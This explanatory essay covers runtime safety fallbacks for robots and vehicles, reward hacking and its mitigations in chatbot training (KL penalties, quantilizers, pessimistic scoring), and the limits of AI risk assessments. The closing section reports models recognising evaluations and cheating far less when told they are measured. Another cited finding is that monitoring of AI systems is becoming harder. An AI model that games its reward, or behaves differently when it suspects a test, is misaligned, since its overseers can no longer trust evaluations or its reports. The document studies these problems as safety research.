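Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield in advance by solving a game in which the environment can make any move that a rough model of it allows. The shield blocks an action only if the environment could then force a safety violation. Its decision depends on where the action can lead, whereas copying the old policy where data are thin depends on how often the action has been tried.

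For continuous controls such as acceleration, a *safety filter* selects the safe command closest to the proposed one. Suppose the car has a gap of 29.5 m and its learned controller proposes to accelerate at 3 m/s². A tenth of a second later, the car would need a gap of 27.8 m but have only 27.5 m, so a Simplex module would brake at 8 m/s² instead. A filter could let the car accelerate at about 1.95 m/s², after which it could still just stop in time. But that would leave no spare room, so the next command would have to be full braking. Practical filters therefore often also limit how fast the system may approach the edge of the safe region.

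*Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) tests a filter on real robots. The filter eliminated constraint violations on a robot arm. On a humanoid whose policy was already trained with a safety-oriented method, it cut violations from 10.04 to 0.80 per second. That is still 48 a minute, so the filter did not fully enforce the constraints on the humanoid.

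### Handing control back

In the original Simplex design, the fallback keeps control until a person re-enables the other controller. A rover left under the fallback would be safe but might never reach its target. Phan and colleagues add a rule for handing control back to the other controller, a neural network, and they retrain it while the fallback is driving.

One simulated rover, normally controlled by a network, moves at up to 0.8 m/s among 12 round obstacles. At top speed it needs 0.2 m to stop, must stay 0.2 m away from obstacles, and needs another centimetre because of blind spots between its sensors. The fallback therefore takes over when the gap to the nearest obstacle would fall below 0.41 m. It stops the rover, turns it to a safe heading and drives on. The network regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. The extra 0.4 m, the distance the rover can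 cover in five control steps, prevents the controllers from alternating at every step.

The fallback took over in only 456 of 10,000 runs. In those runs it drove for about 16 seconds on average, which is longer than the average test run with the network alone, at about 14 seconds.

While the fallback was in control, the researchers recorded the commands the network would have issued, then retrained it with a penalty for those that would have triggered the fallback. In 1,000 test runs, the network proposed an unrecoverable command in 100 before retraining and in 8 afterwards. It reached the target in 865 runs before retraining and in 970 afterwards.

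A fallback that corrects a learner's bad commands without penalising them can leave the learner permanently dependent on correction. In another experiment, Phan and colleagues trained networks to balance a pendulum. When they replaced each unrecoverable command with the fallback's command and used the replacement as the training example, the networks went on to propose unrecoverable commands in all 1,000 test runs, while networks penalised for their own bad commands did so in none.

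### When nobody has verified the fallback

Auto GCAS, a system that keeps fighter aircraft from flying into the ground, uses a preset roll-and-pull manoeuvre as its fallback. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts designs that rely on heavy verification of the fallback with designs that assume nothing about it.

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, take the latter approach. Their system repeats four steps:

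1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback extends it into a plan that should end somewhere permanently safe. For a car, this could be a stop at the side of the road.
3. The decision module simulates the plan. If it is safe throughout, the module stores it and carries out its first command.
4. If the plan fails, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command of the last plan that passed.

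If the system starts with a safe plan and the model used for checking is right, the system always has a safe plan available. The fallback can then be wrong at any step without causing an accident.

Mehmood and colleagues tested this on simulated F-16s, using collision-avoidance neural networks designed for encounters between two aircraft. When three aircraft met, the networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet, well under the 500 feet that counts as a near collision. With the checks, the smallest distance was 1,602 feet, against a required 1,500. With four aircraft, both systems were safe. The networks alone kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, while the checked system let them come within 1,600 feet and took much smaller detours. Checking each plan can therefore reduce performance less than relying on a fallback that reacts too strongly.

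The drawback of checking plans by simulation is the computing time. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. A single processor simulating 15 aircraft in turn would take about eight seconds to check a 30-second plan, while the system chooses new commands every two seconds. The stored plan would keep the aircraft safe in the meantime, but the aircraft would spend much of their time following old plans.

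### A delivery robot with injected faults

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich et al., 2026) tested Simplex on a real wheeled robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path. Twenty times a second, the decision module predicted where the proposed command would take the robot, and accepted the command if a fallback could recover from there. The fallback was a slower path-following controller, a faster one, or both. The robot drove around circles of three sizes while the researchers injected faults at random.

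The table adds up their results for all the circles and fallbacks.

| How far ahead the module predicted | Times a fallback took over | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

Predicting 0.05 seconds ahead was enough in all 4,000 runs of an idealised simulation. The simulation used the same equations as the safety proof, which leave out wheel slip and motor delays.

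Switching earlier did not generally keep the robot in fallback longer. With the slower fallback alone, the average intervention lasted 7 to 25 seconds when the module predicted 0.05 seconds ahead, but only 2 to 3 seconds when it predicted 0.75 seconds ahead, probably because the robot had not strayed as far. The faster fallback on the tightest circle was an exception, with the average intervention growing from 8.8 to 12.7 seconds when the module predicted 0.75 seconds ahead instead of 0.5.

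Jäger and colleagues then let a neural network, trained to imitate a human operator, drive the robot along an urban track. When the system predicted 0.6 seconds ahead, a fallback took over about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds, and the robot stayed within 0.41 m of its path. These figures exclude interventions at the start and end of the route, which the researchers attribute to jumps in the data. Three runs on one route are a small sample, but they suggest that the safeguard interferes very little with a competent controller.

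### Safe but unfinished

The ski-rental bounds give the smallest worst-case loss any rule can achieve. A robot's loss on ordinary tasks has to be measured by experiment, and it can be much more than a second of driving.

*CarryOn* (2026) tests a shield on learned policies for robot arms that must avoid obstacles. With one policy, the shield cut the share of attempts with a safety violation from 71.1% to 22.7% and raised the share that succeeded without a violation from 6.7% to 14.6%. The share that were safe but failed rose from 22.2% to 62.7%, so most of the prevented violations became safe failures. The shield still reduced violations more than extra training on 19,664 safe demonstrations, which left violations in 52.6% of attempts.

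A fallback can reduce task success more when the task requires the robot to go near a hazard. In *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), robot arms had to move objects that usually started out inside the danger zone around a stove or candle. A trial method that pulled the arm back left the success rate at 48% in one task but cut it from 48% to 8% in another. Measured exposure to the hazard fell in the second task, but only because the robot often failed to finish.

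How much caution seems to hurt performance also depends on what counts as success. *PA-SaR* (2026) compares controllers for search-and-rescue robots over 500 runs each, with no switching between controllers. The ordinary controller finished 97.2% of its missions, more than either of two cautious controllers that allow for the robot being knocked off course. If a collision counts as failure, the ordinary controller's success rate drops to 50.2%. The cautious controllers never hit terrain or victims.

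### Late switches and wrong models

To avoid switching too late, a designer can shrink the recoverable region by the furthest the system can move in one control step. The car at 20 m/s moves 2 m in a tenth of a second, so it would need a gap of 29 m instead of 27 m. This takes less computation than simulating each command, but it would block some harmless commands.

A wrong model is harder to deal with. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 5 m/s², it needs 40 m to stop. If it starts braking 27.5 m from the obstacle, it hits it at 11 m/s, as fast as if it had switched half a second late on a dry road. Designers could assume the wettest road at all times, but then the fallback would often brake unnecessarily on dry roads.

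Jäger and colleagues calculate a separate recoverable region for each range of path curvature, and use only the regions for the ranges that the robot is about to meet. This gives the main controller more freedom, but a wrong estimate of the curvature can make an unsafe state look recoverable. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) describes another answer, L1-Simplex, whose fallback estimates how far the machine departs from the model and compensates, provided the error stays within a known bound. The longer prediction on the delivery robot was a cruder remedy that the researchers found by trial, so the evidence for it comes from the tests rather than the proof.

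### Fallbacks that don't work everywhere

Standing still is a safe fallback only if the robot's position stays safe. In *PA-SaR*, the cautious controllers did not reduce collisions with fire, and one of them had more collisions than the ordinary controller. A possible but untested explanation is that when fire reaches a robot's position, the cautious controller rejects the escape route because a knock could send the robot back into the flames.

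The fallback in Phan and colleagues' artificial pancreas has a similar limit. It turns off the insulin pump but cannot remove insulin already in the body, so the decision module has to reject an excessive dose before the pump delivers it.

Several fallbacks can cover more situations than one. In the idealised simulation of the delivery robot, the main controller could drift an average of 44 cm off the path before a switch when both fallbacks were available, compared with 41 cm with only the slower one and 39 cm with only the faster one. But the second fallback also added a new way to fail. All three violations with the 0.5-second prediction happened with both fallbacks available, when control passed directly to the faster one during a recovery.

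Engineers can bound the risk even when a fallback sometimes fails. *A Time-to-Collision Barrier Function Approach to Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Systems* (2026) points out that a collision requires both a breach of the safety margin and a failure of the fallback. If vehicles breach the margin in 1 of 100 encounters and the fallback then works 95% of the time, at most 1 encounter in 2,000 ends in a collision. The 95% has to hold in the encounters where vehicles breach the margin, which may be unusually difficult.

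### Monitors that make the same mistake

Suppose a car's camera network misses a pedestrian. If the module that decides when to switch to the fallback relies on the same network, it also treats the road as clear, and the fallback never takes over. A separately trained monitor may not help much if it learned from similar images.

*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends different algorithms or sensors, because copies of a learned component tend to fail together. For example, the module could measure the gap with a laser scanner. *GURU* (2026) reports that diverse designs are also the established defence in the nuclear industry, where faults shared by identical copies of software are the main common-cause concern in digital control systems.

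Some safety filters are learned. *FAITH* (2026) demonstrates one on a humanoid robot and reports that learning errors leave it without a formal guarantee. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) mathematically checks a learned safety certificate over a limited time ahead while the system runs. This check could catch an error in the certificate, but not a pedestrian missing from the sensor data.

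### Repeated switching

If a system uses the same boundary to hand control to the fallback and to take it back, control can switch back and forth many times a second. Jäger and colleagues warn that filters can have the same problem near the edge of the safe region, where small fluctuations turn the correction on and off, which wears out the motors.

The usual answer is a stricter test for handing control back, like the rover's 0.81 m. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* applies this to a real pendulum that a neural network balances upright. An index combines the pendulum's angles and speeds into one number, which is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable region. The fallback takes over at 1 and keeps control until the index falls below 0.1.

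A wider margin means more time in fallback. In one set of tests in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022), the fallback was in control for 56, 88 and 128 steps at margin settings of 2, 3 and 4. The best setting depends on the system. Phan and colleagues found that the exact margin made little difference to their rover, and Jäger and colleagues found no systematic effect in simulation.

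### Failures outside the test

The guarantee also depends on the safeguard's own software continuing to run. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) stresses that the fallback and the decision module must run in every control cycle, so an operating-system crash that stops either of them removes the protection. On the pendulum, the neural network therefore runs under a separate operating system in its own virtual machine. If the network crashes or its output arrives too late, the fallback takes over.

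A safeguard that works as designed still protects only against the failures it checks for. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that keeping the vehicle safe was not enough to keep its mission on track when high-level commands were faulty. For example, a car could keep a safe distance from everything around it and still follow a faulty command into the wrong lane. The paper proposes checking commands against the mission as well as for crash risk.

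## Does pessimism or staying close to a reference model stop reward hacking?

For a company training a chatbot, the closest thing to a safe baseline is the chatbot as it was before the last stage of training, whose answers are usually acceptable. The company has no verified controller to fall back on and no regulator's table of what good answers are worth. Most safeguards used in the last stage keep the new chatbot close to that earlier *reference model*, or lower the estimated value of answers that look unfamiliar.

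The estimates come from a *reward model*, a program that scores answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how engineers usually build one. People see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The engineers take a language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust it until its scores r fit people's choices under the formula

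probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

An answer that scores one point higher should win 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher should win 88%. Further training then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

These scores are learned estimates of value, so overestimates are the dangerous errors. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) reports that reward models often give too much weight to length, phrasing and style. These features are easy to optimise, so a chatbot can learn to write long, polished answers whether or not they are right.

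### How true quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect without human judges. They treated one large reward model's scores as the truth and used them to label pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models on those labels and optimised against them in two ways. One was *best-of-n sampling*, where the chatbot writes n answers and the one the smaller reward model scores highest is kept. The other was reinforcement learning, which changes the chatbot itself.

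With both methods the small model's score kept rising, while the true score rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-n, the true gain followed

gain = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of distance from the reference model explained below. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning the formula is d(α − β log d). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 well. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better true scores.

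The optimizer's curse alone would not produce the fall. If each score is the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error, a higher score always means higher quality on average, though the gain in quality is smaller than the gain in score. When the errors vary as much as the quality does, the average gain in quality is half the gain in score. A decline in quality means that the errors don't fit this description. For example, padding might raise the score while making the answer worse.

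Those experiments used models from the GPT-3 era, but the problem has persisted. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train a chatbot directly on comparisons, so removing the separate reward model doesn't remove the effect. Even a little optimisation isn't always safe. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) sets out four possible patterns, in which true reward rises throughout, rises and then falls, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers.

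The most recent work connects the safe distance to the amount of data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL divergence allowed. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, which limits how good an answer they can help to find. Moving further than about log M from the reference model therefore gains nothing and risks over-optimisation.

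They tested the claim about data on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, treating a 70-billion-parameter model as the ground truth. With noise-free labels, √log M fitted the results for the two larger reward models better than the three alternatives they tried. For the smallest, it did about as well as log M. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, 500 times as much data would raise it by only 40%, and doubling it from 600 comparisons would take about 130 billion. Collecting more data is therefore an inefficient solution. The tests used no human judges, and they selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a chatbot.

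### A penalty for distance

The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) of a new chatbot π from the reference model π₀ is

KL = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. The logarithm measures how many times likelier the new chatbot is to give an answer, and the formula averages this over the answers the new chatbot gives. If the two are identical, the divergence is zero. If the new chatbot always gives answers from a group that made up 1% of the reference model's, in the same proportions as before, it is log 100, or about 4.6.

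Training commonly maximises

average score − τ × KL,

where τ is the price of distance. In the best solution, each answer's probability is proportional to π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/τ). With τ at 1, each extra point of score makes an answer 2.7 times as likely relative to the others. Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty should stop the chatbot from drifting to where it can exploit the reward model's weaknesses.

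In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty did little more than stopping training early would have done. At a given distance from the reference model, the chatbot's true score was the same with or without the penalty, but the penalty raised the small reward model's score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Early stopping is still useful if somebody knows when to stop, but nobody can see the true score outside such experiments. A safe distance for one method also doesn't carry over to another, because reinforcement learning moved much further from the reference model in KL than best-of-n did for the same improvement.

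### When the errors have heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Enormous errors are then rare, but they can still be likely enough to make the penalty fail.

Suppose the reference model's answers score above t with probability 1/t², and that all the enormous scores are mistakes. A new chatbot behaves in the same way, except that it gives answers scoring above t with probability 10/t. This raises its average score by at least about 10, whatever t is. With t at 1,000, the chatbot gives such answers 1% of the time and the KL divergence is 0.08. With t at 1 million, it gives them once in 100,000 answers and the divergence is 0.00015. As t grows, the penalty shrinks towards zero while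 the average score stays high, with no improvement in true quality. Replacing the 10 with a larger number can make the gain in score as large as desired, and the penalty still shrinks towards zero.

With a light tail, such as a probability of e^(−t), the same trick requires a KL divergence of about 10 however large t is. Kwa and colleagues show that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise true quality without limit. They acknowledge that real errors probably aren't independent of quality.

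They also examined two open reward models, the larger with 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 chatbot answers looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, but its scores for random strings were harder to classify. They then searched for strings with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring string they found 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average score by less than 0.03.

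This is reassuring about those two models, which are small and from 2024 or earlier. It is weak evidence about other kinds of reward, such as trading profits, where extreme values are common. The theorem shows only that the bad policies exist, so training might not find them even with heavy tails.

### Choosing at random from the best 1%

A *quantilizer* limits each action directly. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises this proposal by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. The designer starts with a trusted distribution, such as the actions people would take and how often. The quantilizer ranks these actions by estimated value and picks at random from the best fraction q.

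Let p(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. An action in the best fraction gets p(a)/q, an action outside it gets zero, and one on the boundary gets something in between. So Q(a) is never more than p(a)/q. If h(a) is the harm from an action, which nobody needs to know and which is never negative, then

Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ Σ (p(a)/q)h(a) = (1/q) Σ p(a)h(a).

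The expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. This bound doesn't depend on the estimated values, so it holds no matter how wrong they are or who has manipulated them.

Suppose q = 0.01 and one trusted action in 100,000 does £1 million of damage. The expected harm per decision is then £10 for the trusted distribution and at most £1,000 for the quantilizer. The quantilizer reaches that limit if every harmful action ranks in the top 1%, because it then picks a harmful action once in 1,000 decisions on average. A program that always takes the top-ranked action would do £1 million of damage every time if that action were harmful. But if one trusted action in 100 is harmful, the quantilizer's bound is also £1 million, and it may offer no protection.

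No other rule with the same guarantee gets a higher estimated value than a quantilizer. All the harm could come from a single action, so a rule that is safe against every pattern of harm must keep each action's probability Q(a) at or below p(a)/q. A quantilizer maximizes estimated value by giving the top-ranked actions as much probability as this limit allows, until the total reaches one.

Best-of-n sampling has a similar bound, with n in place of 1/q. The chance that a harmful answer appears among n draws is at most n times the chance in one draw, and best-of-n can only return an answer that was drawn. Best-of-100 therefore multiplies expected harm by at most 100. At the 60,000 draws in the largest test by Gao and colleagues, the bound is too loose to be very useful.

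The guarantee also weakens when decisions combine. If harm comes only from a particular pair of actions, two separate choices with q = 0.01 can make that pair 10,000 times as likely, and three choices can make a harmful triple a million times as likely. Applying the rule once to a whole plan limits the factor to 100, but requires ranking whole plans.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its expected harm. It also warns that lowering q is tempting because it seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. Results from Kwa and colleagues suggest that the improvement may not be real. When errors are sufficiently heavy-tailed and independent of quality, answers that score above an extremely high threshold are on average no better than ordinary ones.

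However, an agent can get more true reward by giving up some observed reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies agents that observe false rewards in some states. It finds that a quantilizing agent may collect much less observed reward than an ordinary learner, but often more true reward.

A less obvious assumption is that the estimate leaves out only harms. *when to use quantilization*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers trusted actions that bring large benefits missing from the estimate. A quantilizer with any q below 1 may drop those actions, and its loss then has no limit. Only copying the trusted distribution keeps the benefits. But if hidden losses can't exceed a small known amount, taking the top-ranked action may be best.

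### Which limits can a high score overcome?

Suppose a reference model gives a flawed answer 0.1% of the time, and the reward model scores that answer far too high. All other answers score 0. The table gives the chance that each method produces the flawed answer.

| | Flawed answer scores 5 | Scores 10 | Scores 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, τ = 1 | 13% | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| KL penalty, scores capped at 5 | 13% | 13% | 13% |
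| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Best-of-100 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A large enough score outweighs the KL penalty, whatever the penalty's coefficient τ. Under the other three rules, pushing the score up further gains nothing, just as the lender gained nothing by pushing its risk estimate below φb. The capped score is most like a capital floor because it puts a ceiling on estimated value. If all scores lie between 0 and c, the KL penalty's solution can multiply an answer's probability by at most e^(c/τ), which is 148 here, so expected harm can grow by at most the same factor. Kwa and colleagues also point out that a bounded reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure.

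A fixed KL budget limits reward hacking less than it appears to, because KL is an average over answers. Best-of-100 sampling has a KL divergence of at most 3.6 from the reference model, but another policy with the same divergence could give the flawed answer 62% of the time.

A penalty can rule out harmful actions when a safe action is always available. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) subtracts λ times an overseer's warning signal from each action's estimated value, and breaks ties in favour of a baseline action known to be harmless. Suppose no action's estimated value exceeds the baseline's by more than B, and the signal for every harmful action is at least κ higher than for the baseline. Then a λ of B/κ, or 20 if B is 10 and κ is 0.5, is enough to keep harmful actions from being chosen. But if the signal for even one harmful action is no higher than for the baseline,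 no positive κ exists and no λ is guaranteed to be enough.

### Lowering the score of unfamiliar answers

Pessimistic scoring applies the idea behind penalties for rarely tried actions in offline reinforcement learning. The difficulty is to measure how unfamiliar an answer is when almost every answer is a new string of words. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) do this with a second network:

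1. They freeze the reward model and record the internal numbers that its first ten layers produce for an answer.
2. They train a simpler network to predict those numbers, using ordinary answers from the chatbot. This needs questions but no human ratings.
3. For a new answer, they measure the squared difference between the predicted numbers and the actual ones. The prediction is usually good for familiar kinds of answer and bad for strange ones.
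4. They subtract a multiple of this error from the reward model's score and choose the answer with the highest result.

The chatbot was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and the reward model came from the OpenAssistant project. The second network learned from at most 5,000 examples based on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The tests used new GSM8K problems, the harder maths problems of MATH-500, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult, mostly non-mathematical reasoning tasks. The chatbot wrote up to 512 answers to each question. The table gives the percentage of chosen answers that were correct, first with the best number of answers to choose from and then with 512.

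| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

On GSM8K, adding the penalty raised the peak by 3.3 points and removed most of the later decline. The paper's headline gain of 15.5% comes from comparing the combined method at its best with the reward model at 512 answers. When both use 512 answers, the gain is 9.6 points, or about 13%.

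On the other two sets, choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model worked best. Yu and colleagues think that the reward model had become misleading on these harder problems. On BIG-Bench Hard, the penalty slowed the decline but did not stop it, because the misleading scores still influenced which answer was chosen.

Part of the benefit may come from formatting, because a network trained on properly formatted answers can detect that a required final line is missing without evaluating the mathematics. In one example, the reward model ranked a wrong answer without that line first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. For another question, a short correct answer in the required format rose from 976th to first.

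The penalty's weight mattered, but it didn't need precise tuning. On a scale from 0 (only the reward model) to 1 (only familiarity), accuracy on GSM8K with 512 answers was 71.2% at 0, 72.5% at 0.2, 80.2% at 0.6 and 81.0% at 0.8. What the second network had to predict mattered more. When it had to predict the output of a random network, accuracy with 512 answers never exceeded 74.9%. A more elaborate predictor matched the reward model's scores more closely but did slightly worse, because it had also become too good at predicting the scores of strange answers.

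Yu and colleagues prove that their method has an advantage in a simplified setting, where the reward model is wrong only about unfamiliar features. The proof doesn't cover errors in ordinary-looking answers. They also used the method only to select among answers from a fixed chatbot. A chatbot trained against the combined score might learn to write wrong answers that look familiar.

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) build a penalty for use during training. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each answer into a short internal description that keeps what helps predict people's preferences and as little else as possible. Across four language models and 15 datasets, the descriptions of answers that exploited the reward model were outliers.

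The penalty grows with an answer's distance from the reference model's usual descriptions, scaled by how much those descriptions normally vary in each direction. Miao and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a form of pessimism. They prefer it to the usual KL penalty, which restricts the probability of each word and so also discourages harmless changes in wording.

The same distance can also be used to detect reward hacking during training. If the usual descriptions follow a normal distribution, about 1% of ordinary answers will fall beyond the 1% threshold. A much higher share during training suggests reward hacking and is a reason to stop. But the researchers used GPT-4 to identify the answers that exploited the reward model, so the evidence doesn't cover exploits that GPT-4 misses.

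### Several reward models with the same mistake

Another way to be pessimistic is to train several reward models and use the lowest score, as Fujimoto and colleagues do with two value estimates. Suppose three models each give a short, correct answer 2 points and give a padded, wrong one 5, 4 and 1. The short answer wins because its lowest score is 2 and the padded answer's is 1, even though the padded answer has a higher average.

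If the third model also overrates padding and gives that answer 4, the minimum is 4 and the padded answer wins. A penalty for disagreement fails too, because the models now agree closely. Reward models trained on the same comparisons may well share such a mistake, since they learn from the same judges. Yu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, which found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

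Ensembles also require training and running several large models. Duan and colleagues avoid this with a single reward model that treats each score as uncertain and bases it on a small number of features. They report less over-optimisation than with strong alternatives, but a bias shared by all the human judgements could still look like a genuine preference.

### What the limits cost

Staying close to a reference model restricts good answers as much as bad ones. If the reference model would find a brilliant solution once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 finds it at most once in 10,000. Neither a quantilizer nor a KL penalty can produce a solution that the reference model would never find.

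The average gain is limited too. In the model by Aouad and colleagues, where the quality of answers is normally distributed, a KL divergence of K allows an improvement of at most √(2K) standard deviations. Improving by one standard deviation needs a divergence of at least 0.5, and improving by three needs at least 4.5. This restriction is modest when the reference model is already good, but severe when the aim is to go far beyond it.

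Pessimistic scoring has a different drawback, which is that it marks down a correct and original proof in the same way as a strange mistake. It can still favour an unusual answer if the reward model scores it highly enough. Training the second network on more varied answers would reduce the penalty on original proofs, but if those answers included successful tricks, it would reduce the penalty on the tricks as well.

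Engineers can get past the limit by making each improved chatbot the reference model for the next round. The guarantee then limits each chatbot's expected harm only relative to the one before it. With a quantilizer at q = 0.1, expected harm is at most 10 times that of the original distribution after one round, but the bound rises to 100,000 times after five rounds.

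## Are crude measures used as floors under assessments of AI models?

AI regulation has no close equivalent of the capital floor. There is no agreed number for a model's risk, so regulators can't set a floor at 72.5% of it. But some cruder rules serve part of the same purpose. The European Union places legal duties on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computation, even if the models look harmless in tests. Some developers also apply stronger safeguards when their tests can't rule out a dangerous ability.

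### Why tests can make a model look safer than it is

A test can show that a model is able to do something, but a failure may only mean that the testers didn't bring out the model's full ability. Suppose a model writes working malware in 5% of attempts. A tester who tries once will probably see it fail, but one who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one success. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or having the model reason step by step. It thought the effect on its results was probably small (Anthropic 2026, online policy history).

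Users can also add *scaffolding*, which is software that gives a model tools and lets it work through a task in stages. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, scaffolding is still a key factor in improving AI systems' abilities. A low test result can therefore go out of date even if the model doesn't change.

Developers benefit when a model's estimated risk is low because they can release it sooner and with fewer restrictions. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's own experts draft its risk reports, and the chief executive and one other officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. Outsiders also review the reports, but the company sets some of the conditions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, based its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*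 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto the review, though it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

METR's review of another section shows how much can depend on judgement. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, and its August 2026 report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR thought the public version understated the acceleration, and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private one. In an example from Anthropic's policy, normal progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in scale each year, so doubling the pace means an 81-fold increase. A factor of 1.97 would mean a 76-fold increase, and nobody can measure progress precisely enough to distinguish 76-fold from 81-fold.

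Most of the relevant researchers at METR also leaned towards the view that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold, so this is not evidence of gaming. But unlike a bank, which can't change the Basel table, Anthropic also writes the threshold, and it revised the definition in April and July 2026.

A newer difficulty is that models may notice that they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

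A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't bias a result if the model behaves the same way regardless. Anthropic's audit found that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company offers little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

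A small experiment suggests that a model can cheat much less when told that its behaviour is being measured. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's cheating only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative. If the result holds up, a test that the model recognises could understate cheating by a factor of almost five, and repeating the test would not correct the error.

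Monitoring after release could catch some of what the tests miss. Often, another AI system does this by reading the model's actions and written reasoning. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's article, find that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that awareness of tests may be more common than the company believes, and that its models may have stronger hidden abilities.

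### The EU's compute threshold

A model can't change the amount of computation used to train it by noticing a test. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose *systemic risk* if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in total. Systemic risks are risks that are specific to the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU market. The European Commission can also designate other models as posing systemic risk, according to its July 2025 guidelines (reproduced in PPC Land, 2025).

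The provider of such a model must notify the Commission and take steps to make the model safe and secure. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that this applies to open-source models too.

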